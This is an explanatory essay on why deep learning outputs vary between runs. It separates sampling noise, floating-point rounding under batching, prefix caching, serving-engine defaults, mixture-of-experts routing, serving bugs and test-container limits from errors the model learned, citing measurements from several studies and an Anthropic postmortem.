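# Unpredictable behaviour in deep learning systems: what comes from the model and what comes from the infrastructure

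## Repeatable behaviour and predictable behaviour

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds programs out of large neural networks. Developers design the network, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand. The finished system can surprise both its users and its developers. Sometimes it gives different answers to the same question, and sometimes it consistently gives an answer that nobody expected or wanted. Hardware and serving software (the programs that run a model for its users) cause much of the variation between runs, while a consistent but unwanted answer comes from what the network learned. People call both problems "unpredictable", so they can easily assume that a remedy for one will also fix the other.

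### How a language model produces an output

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of tokens from one attempt at a task, or of actions when the model operates other software.

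Settings determine how the software picks each token. In sampling, it draws the token at random according to the model's probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is. A high value flattens the probabilities, while a low one concentrates them on the most probable tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. A seed is a number that sets the starting point of a random generator, so the same seed gives the same series of draws. The sampling seed fixes the choice of tokens, while the training seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

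Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Nearly everything people type into a chatbot is new in some respect, so most of what they see depends on how the model generalises. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used for training or testing and those the model receives in use. For example, a support chatbot that passed its tests on polite complaints in English may later receive angry ones in Portuguese. A generalisation failure occurs when what the model learned causes it to behave on new inputs in ways the developers did not intend.

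### Four things that fix the outcome

A short piece of notation keeps the sources of variation apart:

$$Y = f(W, X, S, C)$$

Here $Y$ is the output, $W$ the weights, $X$ the input (the user's words plus any instructions, documents or earlier conversation around them), $S$ the sampling seed, and $C$ the computing conditions. These conditions include the type and number of processors, the numerical format, the software version, whatever else the server is handling at that moment, and, in a test, the state of the environment. If $W$, $X$, $S$ and $C$ are all fixed, $Y$ is fixed too. This is almost true by definition, because if $Y$ still changed, an investigator would conclude that $C$ was missing something. Each kind of variation corresponds to changing one of the four terms while the others stay fixed.

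| Only this changes | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | infrastructure nondeterminism | the same request reaches a quiet server, then a busy one |
| $S$ | sampling noise | the same request at temperature 0.7, with two sampling seeds |
| $X$ | input sensitivity | "Summarise this contract" becomes "Give me a summary of this contract" |
| $W$ | training variation | two networks of one design, trained from different training seeds |

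The distinction between $X$ and $C$ needs some care. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) points out that a typical server is deterministic in the sense that it returns exactly the same results when given exactly the same set of requests. But no single user controls that set. Other people's requests change how the server groups its work, which changes the order in which the processor adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. From the user's point of view, $X$ stayed the same and $C$ changed. The post proposes fixing this with batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it.

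Sampling noise is intentional, so a user who gets two different poems from a chatbot at temperature 0.7 has not found a defect in the server or the training. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates this intended randomness from the kind that persists at temperature zero. *LLM-42* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable serving, also treats differences that come from sampling settings as intentional. Drawing tokens at random is useful because it gives varied text, and on mathematical problems a vote over several sampled solutions is often more accurate than a single greedy one.

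Users cannot always make this choice, though. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) cites Google documentation that lists temperature and two related sampling controls as settings that Google's models ignore from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept the providers' defaults for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because these models offered no temperature setting. An outsider who tests such a model cannot switch the sampling off, so some of what looks like infrastructure nondeterminism may be ordinary sampling noise.

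Joshi and colleagues go on to argue that "deterministic inference kills". In their view, a language model represents a whole distribution of possible outputs, and reducing it to one canonical output hides the model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning and its rare but dangerous responses. This is a fair objection to freezing $S$, as in greedy decoding or judging a model by one run. Batch-invariant arithmetic freezes part of $C$ and leaves $S$ free, so an operator can still draw a thousand samples from a thousand seeds and then reproduce any one of them for inspection. The paper presents itself as a reply to Thinking Machines Lab, but most of its argument does not apply to that lab's proposal.

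### A loaded die and a hash function

A system is repeatable if the same input to the same model gives the same output every time. It is predictable if an observer can say in advance, with measured accuracy, what it will do or how often. A system can have either property without the other.

If a die is loaded to land on six half the time, no one can repeat a roll at will, but anyone who knows the odds can forecast about 500 sixes in 1,000 rolls. The actual count will be within about 30 of that forecast about 95% of the time.

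A hash function is the reverse case, because its output is repeatable but hard to predict. It is a program that turns any file into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. But changing one letter in the file produces an entirely different string, and there is no known way to tell what it will be without running the program.

If a system is repeatable, someone who has already run an input can predict what that exact input will produce next time. This is useful for tests and audits, where people do send the same input twice, but repeatability alone doesn't help predict the output for a new input. Recorded hashes, for example, don't help predict the hash of a new input. How much a language model's recorded answers help predict its answer to a new input depends on how regularly the model generalises.

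Joshi and colleagues use the term distributional reproducibility when individual outputs differ but the success rates and the spread of outcomes stay the same. They distinguish it from both bit-for-bit identity and stability of meaning alone. For many purposes, this property is more useful than exact repeatability. A firm that handles 10,000 requests a day can plan around a known failure rate of 2%, provided the rate holds. It can do much less with a system that gives identical answers to identical requests but fails at a rate nobody has measured.

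Researchers often use "predictability" more narrowly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats it as calibration, meaning whether the system is correct when it is confident. Rabanser and colleagues use it in much the same way, taking the forecast from the system's own stated confidence, whereas the definition above allows any observer to use any method. Even in this narrower sense, predictability can improve while repeatability stays low. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, five times per task, and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models but outcome consistency remained low. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. Their score for one task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the system fails five times out of five scores a perfect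 1, the same as one it completes every time, so the score is a sound measure of repeatability but should never be read as a measure of quality.

### The same invented citation every time

Consider a language model with greedy decoding, on hardware that performs every sum in the same order. A lawyer asks it for a precedent, and it cites a case that does not exist, giving a court, a year and a page number. When she asks again, it gives the same citation. All four terms of the equation are fixed, so an engineer has no variation left to remove, but the case is still invented, and she could not have detected this by comparing runs.

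*Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, an essay responding to how readers took up the Thinking Machines post, focuses on such cases. It notes that a network with fixed weights is, in principle, a deterministic function, so the variation that comes from grouping requests lies in the infrastructure, and better infrastructure can remove it. But the essay argues that most people who complain of unpredictable AI have other problems in mind, such as made-up citations, refusals that disappear when a request is rephrased, and faulty reasoning. It attributes these to a training objective that rewards plausible text over accurate text, so they would remain even if every provider adopted batch-invariant arithmetic.

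The essay also claims that a mistake that repeats may look more authoritative than one that varies, since a reader who sees the answer change has some warning. It adds that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, is more useful to an attacker if it works every time. The essay still does not oppose repeatable serving, which it accepts is essential for scientific work and oversight.

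The essay argues from how the systems work and reports no measurements, so its claims need checking against experiments. The evidence supports its claim about consistent errors. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three commercial models from late 2025 a table of gene statistics and ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero. Asked to pick 20 genes from a borderline group, each model returned the same set on every run. In a separate ranking task, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 20 identifiers per run that appear nowhere in the table. They looked like real gene identifiers and recurred from run to run, which closely resembles the lawyer's phantom precedent.

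This is one dataset, and some of Riasat's other scores are less reliable. The borderline prompt instructed the models to weigh both the size of each gene's effect and the statistical evidence, but the reference ranking used only adjusted p-values, so a model could lose marks by following instructions. The invented identifiers do not have this problem, because each name can be checked against the table.

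Errors can also persist across random samples, so that even varying $S$ freely does not expose them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong and all meant the same thing. Across nine models of different sizes, these errors held steady or became slightly more common as model size increased, while errors that varied between samples became much less common.

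The point about unstable refusals needs less evidence because it follows from the notation. Holding $C$ fixed does not limit how much $Y$ changes when $X$ changes. The claim about false authority is plausible, but it is about human readers, and the essay presents no study of them to support it.

### Where the division is too sharp

The essay assigns the two kinds of unpredictability to different "layers", the infrastructure and the model. This division is mostly sound as a guide to remedies, but it leaves out half of what determines how much trouble the infrastructure causes.

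A rounding difference is minute, and usually it changes nothing, because the most probable token wins by a comfortable distance. The exception is a near-tie, a step at which the two most probable tokens have almost equal probability. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and something else. If the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a slightly different order of addition can swap them, and from that word on the two texts may part company. Put generally, let $g$ be the lead of the top token over the runner-up under one set of conditions, and let $e$ be the change in that lead when the conditions change. The greedy choice flips when

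$$e < -g.$$

Apart from rounding, the weights and the input determine the lead $g$. Even $e$, which the hardware triggers, depends partly on the network, because the later layers it passes through may shrink or enlarge it before it reaches the output.

If that is right, the same change of hardware should affect some models far more than others, and it does. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under the same 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, in the 16-bit number format BF16. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points for one reasoning model and 1.71 for a non-reasoning model of similar size. They also found that the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens was often tiny in reasoning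 models.

The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which gave the reasoning models many more chances to meet a near-tie. The same two models also differed much less on another mathematics benchmark, MATH500 (1.04 against 0.83). But longer working is part of how a reasoning model behaves, so the unequal token limits change the explanation more than the conclusion. The hardware also mattered, since the spread of 9.15 fell to zero in a 32-bit format. The spread required both coarse rounding and a susceptible model.

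Studies of numerical effects suggest the same. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. Most changes had no lasting effect, but a few made the model's internal state jump. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a continuous feedback loop rather than ordinary text generation. In its experiments, changing only the batching made 190 of 192 runs of a small model diverge in a chaotic regime, while 182 of 192 runs in a periodic regime stayed close together.

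Infrastructure nondeterminism is therefore still defined by a change in $C$ alone, but its size depends partly on the model. Once the arithmetic repeats exactly, the model picks "eggs" every time it sees the same prompt, yet it still gives "eggs" and "butter" almost the same probability. Changing "the recipe calls for" to "the recipe needs" may well change the answer to "butter".

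## How hardware and serving software change a model's output

### Why the order of addition matters

The rounding difference that can swap "eggs" for "butter" starts with the way a computer stores numbers. It keeps a fixed number of leading digits, rounds off the rest, and records separately how large the number is. This method, called floating-point arithmetic, lets one format hold both very large and very small values. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a decimal format that keeps three digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 because the exact answer, 1253.4, needs five.

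Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions matters. Take 1230, 4 and 4 in the same three-digit format. If the computer adds the 4s to 1230 one at a time, it rounds 1234 down to 1230 each time, and both 4s disappear. If it adds the 4s to each other first, it gets 8, and then it rounds 1238 up to 1240:

$$(1230+4)+4 \to 1230, \qquad 1230+(4+4) \to 1240.$$

Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the total can depend on how the numbers are bracketed. A short program in the lab's post adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all very close to the true total of zero.

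Real formats work in binary and differ in how many digits they keep. After the leading digit, the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23 binary digits, while the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 store 10 and 7. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so any result between them must be rounded to one of the two. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same answer for these numbers, but order does matter for other triples, such as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

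### How a busy server changes the order

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. On a graphics processor (GPU), it consists of a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Each entry in the product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of terms. A kernel can assign a whole sum to one of the GPU's cores, or split it among several cores and then combine their partial sums. The two methods group the additions differently, so rounding can lead to different results.

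Thinking Machines Lab argues that differences in timing between cores, a common explanation for varying outputs, are the wrong explanation for language models, because their forward pass usually contains no atomic adds. In an atomic add, cores working in parallel each add their piece to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order of addition depends on which core finishes first, so even an exact rerun can produce a different result. Most neural network libraries now combine the pieces in a fixed order, with almost no loss of speed. The lab's post includes a check in which a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, and every result is identical to the last bit.

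The post illustrates the timing explanation with a passage that appears in a paper by Yuan and colleagues, who attribute the changing order to "thread scheduling". Their experiments do not show whether this is correct, because they compare different hardware settings rather than repeated runs of one setting. Later work that did repeat identical runs supports the lab. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each input twice on its own before running it alongside others. In every valid test, the two solo runs ranked the same token first at every step.

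A server groups requests into batches because it can process many together much faster than one at a time, and the size of these batches varies with the server's load. A large batch contains enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which has its own internal order of addition. The kernel always makes the same choices for a given batch size, so an identical batch always gives an identical result.

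The lab concludes that changing load is the main reason the outputs of nearly all commercial language model services vary at temperature zero. It tested this on its own server, so the claim about other companies is an inference. The inference is well founded because the kernels in common use are not batch-invariant and every large service has a fluctuating load.

The effect of batching is easy to miss because it depends on the exact dimensions of the calculation, such as input length and batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching changed the difference in score between the top two tokens in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. With inputs of 256 tokens, the difference changed at about 55% of steps for batches of 8, 16 and 32. With inputs of 512 tokens, it never changed. At 320 and 384 tokens, it changed with batches of 8 and 16 but not with 32. A tester who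 used only 512-token inputs would conclude that the server had no problem. These results come from one kernel library on one type of GPU, and there is no reason to expect the same input lengths to be safe elsewhere. The researchers also found that the same kind of operation gave bit-identical results on an Apple processor whatever the batch size, so batch dependence is a design choice in the software and does not follow from floating-point arithmetic alone.

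### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, with each answer running to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The 8 "New York City" answers account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

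When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the best evidence for the lab's explanation, because the switch removed all of the variation. The test used only one prompt and one model, though, so the count of 80 versions can't be used to predict how many another request would produce.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes a token in five models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They counted only up to the first difference in each answer, because after that the model is continuing a different text. On three mathematics and programming benchmarks, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens changed. At a rate of 0.5%, one token in 200 changes, so an answer of several hundred tokens will often contain a changed token.

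### "Know" or "have"

Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. Under one hardware setting, the model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". Under another, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have", so the greedy choice changed from "know" to "have".

A lead of almost six percentage points looks far too large for a rounding error to remove. It looks smaller in terms of logits, the raw scores that the model computes for each token before it converts them to probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

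$$\ln\frac{0.4975}{0.4391} \approx 0.125.$$

In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the two logits were in that range, "know" was ahead by the smallest amount the format can express there, and a single rounding step was enough to remove its lead. The range is a guess because the paper does not report the logits, but the figures fit it closely. In their BF16 tests, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found a median gap of 0.125 at the steps where batching changed the token.

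*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPU types and batch sizes, and found that those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. The conversion from logits to probabilities also explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens, a shift of 0.125 in the gap between their logits moves a probability of 50% by about three percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about a tenth of a point.

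Near-ties account for almost all the flips in most of the models researchers have examined. In one FP16 test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 62 flips in 32,640 steps, and all of them came from the 4% of steps with a logit gap below 0.05. In a separate comparison of formats on the same model, they counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. In four of Chu and colleagues' five models, the token from the other run was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about a tenth of the flips went to a token outside the top 50, which a near-tie between the two leading tokens cannot explain.

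### Accuracy and length on different hardware

A changed token often does no harm, as the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace show. Yuan and colleagues compared four models under 12 hardware settings, and their results give some idea of when it does. The settings combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights each. Two were reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and two were ordinary chat models. Their greedy results on AIME'24 varied across the settings as follows.

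| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The accuracy columns give standard deviations in percentage points. The length column gives the standard deviation in tokens for a typical problem, so a change of hardware could lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning by thousands of tokens. In research on shortening reasoning, the reduction a method appears to achieve may be smaller than the difference in length between two servers.

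AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems, but it is still surprisingly large. If every problem were a separate coin toss in every setting, the expected standard deviation would be about 9.1 points, and a real model should vary less because it solves some problems every time and fails others every time. The estimate of 9.15 is rough because it comes from only 12 settings, and the true figure may well be lower. The other reasoning model varied more in FP16 than in the coarser BF16, which also suggests that chance strongly affected these numbers.

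The evidence that the text itself changes is much stronger. In BF16, the first reasoning model gave differing outputs on all 30 AIME problems, and the 12 answers first diverged after about 46 tokens on average. In FP16, they still differed on every problem but diverged after about 430 tokens, and in FP32 they did not differ. On MATH500, 99.6% of the same model's answers differed in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and most of these changes cancelled out over the 500 problems. Some MATH500 answers still differed in FP32, but the paper gives their share as 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another.

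Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling and argue that low precision adds variation beyond the sampling itself, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they averaged 16 sampled runs per problem on AIME'24, the first reasoning model's accuracy varied across settings by 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 runs, it varied by 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so accuracy varied more in the more precise format. Ordinary sampling noise can explain most of this, since it affects both formats equally.

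### Caches and serving engines

Prefix caching, like server load, can change the arithmetic. To save computation, servers keep the intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This is especially useful for agents, models that act through other software over many steps, because an agent resends its whole growing transcript at each step.

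Reusing those results can change the answer, though it shouldn't, because it can alter how the kernel divides up a sum. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. If it processes 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. If 80 of them are already in the cache and it handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48. Using five blocks instead of four changes how the numbers are grouped when they are added.

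*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of prefix caching, using greedy decoding and one request at a time to rule out effects from batching. Models carried out 80 multi-step tasks that required software tools. Without caching, repeated runs produced identical tokens and recorded probabilities in all ten configurations. Turning caching on changed the trajectory of one 7-billion-parameter model in 37.4% of tasks.

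That share rose to 82.5% when the researchers used a version of the model that stores each weight in about four bits to save memory. Near-ties were only slightly more common in compressed versions, but the cache's effect on the gap between the top two tokens grew almost fivefold from the 16-bit version to a three-bit one. When the researchers ran the four-bit weights through the 16-bit kernels, the share fell back to about its 16-bit level. The higher share therefore came mainly from the kernels that handle compressed weights and much less from the compression itself.

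The study also found that earlier requests could affect later ones. One of the two serving programs, llama.cpp, keeps a second store of whole past conversations by default. On the four-bit model, with the tasks in their standard order, this setting changed the share of tasks that differed between two runs of the same workload by 37.5 percentage points. With the store on and the tasks in five random orders, the share was between 20% and 29%. Restoring the cache to the same state before each run eliminated the differences. The contents of the cache belong to $C$ in the notation of the first section, and a log that records only the model, the prompt and the settings omits something that helped determine the output. On a set of school mathematics problems, the cache changed which answers were correct but made no detectable difference to overall accuracy.

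Larger differences appear between serving engines, the programs that load and run a model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights through six engines with greedy decoding, one request at a time, on the same type of GPU. On a mathematics benchmark, one reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer. The scores from the other five engines were within 4.9 points of each other. Pape and colleagues trace part of the variation to engine defaults that adjust the logits before the program picks a token, so rounding does not explain the whole 16.6-point gap. An operator can correct such a default once someone notices it.

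The choice of engine can also affect safety test results. The same reasoning model's vulnerability to a standard set of jailbreak prompts differed by 8.9 percentage points between two engines. Safety results from one engine may therefore not hold for the same weights on another.

### Near-ties between experts

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts, and the layer uses only the few with the highest scores, which saves computation. If two experts have almost equal scores at the cut-off, a rounding difference can decide which of them processes the token. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that the choice of experts near such a tie can differ from run to run or from one machine to another. Dense models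 don't have this problem because every token goes through the whole network.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routers choose different experts when the same model runs on different software. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer 2,048 mathematics problems on one engine, then ran the same text through a second engine with the same weights. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. These figures show how many routing decisions are close enough to change between engines, but they are weak evidence of how often routing changes between two requests to one server, because one engine was built for generating text and the other for training.

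A change in the chosen experts doesn't necessarily change a model's answer, so counting changed experts exaggerates the damage. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examined models made by merging other models, where routing changes for reasons unrelated to rounding. Even when the chosen experts changed, the layer's combined output usually pointed in nearly the same direction as before, with an average similarity between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

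But Ma and colleagues have direct evidence that routing matters in their case. They measured the difference between the two engines' token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. It was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for a dense model from the same family. When they made the second engine reuse the first engine's expert choices, the mixture-of-experts figure fell to 0.00075. Changed routing therefore accounted for about half of that model's divergence and most of the gap between the two models.

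### Faults that look like a change in the model

The effects described so far can occur even when all the software works as intended. Serving software can also have bugs, and to users a bug can look as if the company has switched to a worse model. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers, and some suspected that the company was saving money at busy times. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributes the trouble to three overlapping bugs. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually detailed.

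On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests over its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

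A separate mistake on 25 August affected servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, so an answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in approximate top-k, a fast method for narrowing Claude's choice of next token to the most probable candidates. It sometimes returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because some operations ran in BF16 and others in FP32 and could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, which also hid the top-k bug. In late August 2025, they rewrote this part of the software and removed the workaround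 because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the top-k bug.

This bug was very hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

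These faults can do more harm than ordinary rounding. A rounding difference usually swaps two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, so the text stays sensible at that point even if it continues differently. A broken selection step can drop a token that was far more probable than any other, and a tester who looks only for near-ties would miss the error.

Anthropic's own tests did not catch the bugs. The company relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it admits that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they often don't lower the final score. The bugs may also have affected too few requests to show up in the scores. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a benchmark score can fall by at most 0.8 points, even if every one of those answers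 is wrong, and few benchmarks can detect a change that small. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

### When the test environment changes the score

An agent's result depends on the computer it works on as well as the computer that runs the model. In a coding test, an agent installs software, writes programs and runs them inside a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on memory and processing power. If the agent exceeds the memory limit even briefly, the system may shut down the container, causing the attempt to fail.

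Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested how limits on memory and processing power affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of both for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit than with the strict one, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

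Raising the resources to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change by more than chance would explain. Most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on their way to a correct solution anyway. Going from three times the recommended amount to no limit cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The additional memory let the agent use methods that could not have worked before, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive test programs.

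In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of standard data science tools, which works if there is plenty of memory but crashes the container under a strict limit before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects models differently depending on their usual approach, and it can change which of two models scores higher. Calling this part of the 6 points noise would be misleading, because an agent with unlimited memory is taking an easier test.

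The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose programming problems need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this properly. It advises readers to be sceptical of gaps of less than 3 points between models on such benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched the resource settings.

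## Making runs repeatable and what it costs

An operator who controls the server can remove most of the variation that comes from rounding and batching, but most methods of doing so make the server slower. Engineers measure the slowdown either as a drop in throughput, the number of tokens per second that the server generates for all its users together, or as an increase in latency, the time that one user waits.

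### One order of addition for every batch

Only three kinds of operation in a typical forward pass add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, which rescales a token's internal values to a standard size; matrix multiplication, which applies the weights; and attention, which lets each token use information from earlier tokens. Thinking Machines Lab had to keep the order of addition constant in all three to make a whole model batch-invariant on one GPU.

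Normalisation was the easiest operation to make repeatable. The kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core, whatever the batch size. A small batch leaves some cores idle, but it finishes quickly anyway. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every batch. This ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention was harder because the kernel has to split a single sum among cores. Late in a long text, each new token needs a very long sum, and there is often too little other work to keep the GPU busy. The usual method chooses the number of pieces to suit the load, so it might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one time and two of 500 at another. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always give three pieces of 256 and one of 232. It also made the engine store new tokens in the cache before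 the sum begins, so that cached and new tokens share the same blocks and prefix caching no longer changes the result.

The lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU. They took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used serving engine, 55 seconds with the first invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The kernels keep changes in load from affecting a request's results, but a different GPU or software version may still give different numbers. vLLM and SGLang, another popular engine, now have deterministic modes that use the same approach.

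*LLM-42* reports a larger slowdown. On one matrix size from an 8-billion-weight model, the lab's matrix multiplication kernel was 63% slower than NVIDIA's library, partly because it does not use some features of newer GPUs. Another drawback, according to the paper, is that every request in a batch has to use the same kernels. Eleven simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens per second in SGLang's ordinary mode. When one of them needed repeatable output, the whole batch switched to invariant kernels and throughput fell 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

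### More digits

With higher precision, the order of addition can still change, but the resulting differences are much smaller. In the small model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, the smallest change that batching made to the gap between the top two tokens was 8,192 times smaller in FP32 than in FP16. But running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues.

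One remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but all the arithmetic still runs in FP32, so it should not be expected to run at 16-bit speed.

LayerCast does not guarantee identical outputs. In a test of one reasoning model on MATH500, up to 3.4% of its answers still differed between hardware settings. If the scores of two candidate tokens are close enough, rounding in any number format can change which one ranks first.

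But those settings included two types of GPU and two different numbers of GPUs, and batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee matching results when the hardware changes. FP32 arithmetic is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants colleagues with other machines to get nearly the same results, though it is unsuitable for an auditor who has to match an output exactly. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. If there is enough computing power, they prefer repeated random samples, reported with an average and error bars.

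### Generating first and checking afterwards

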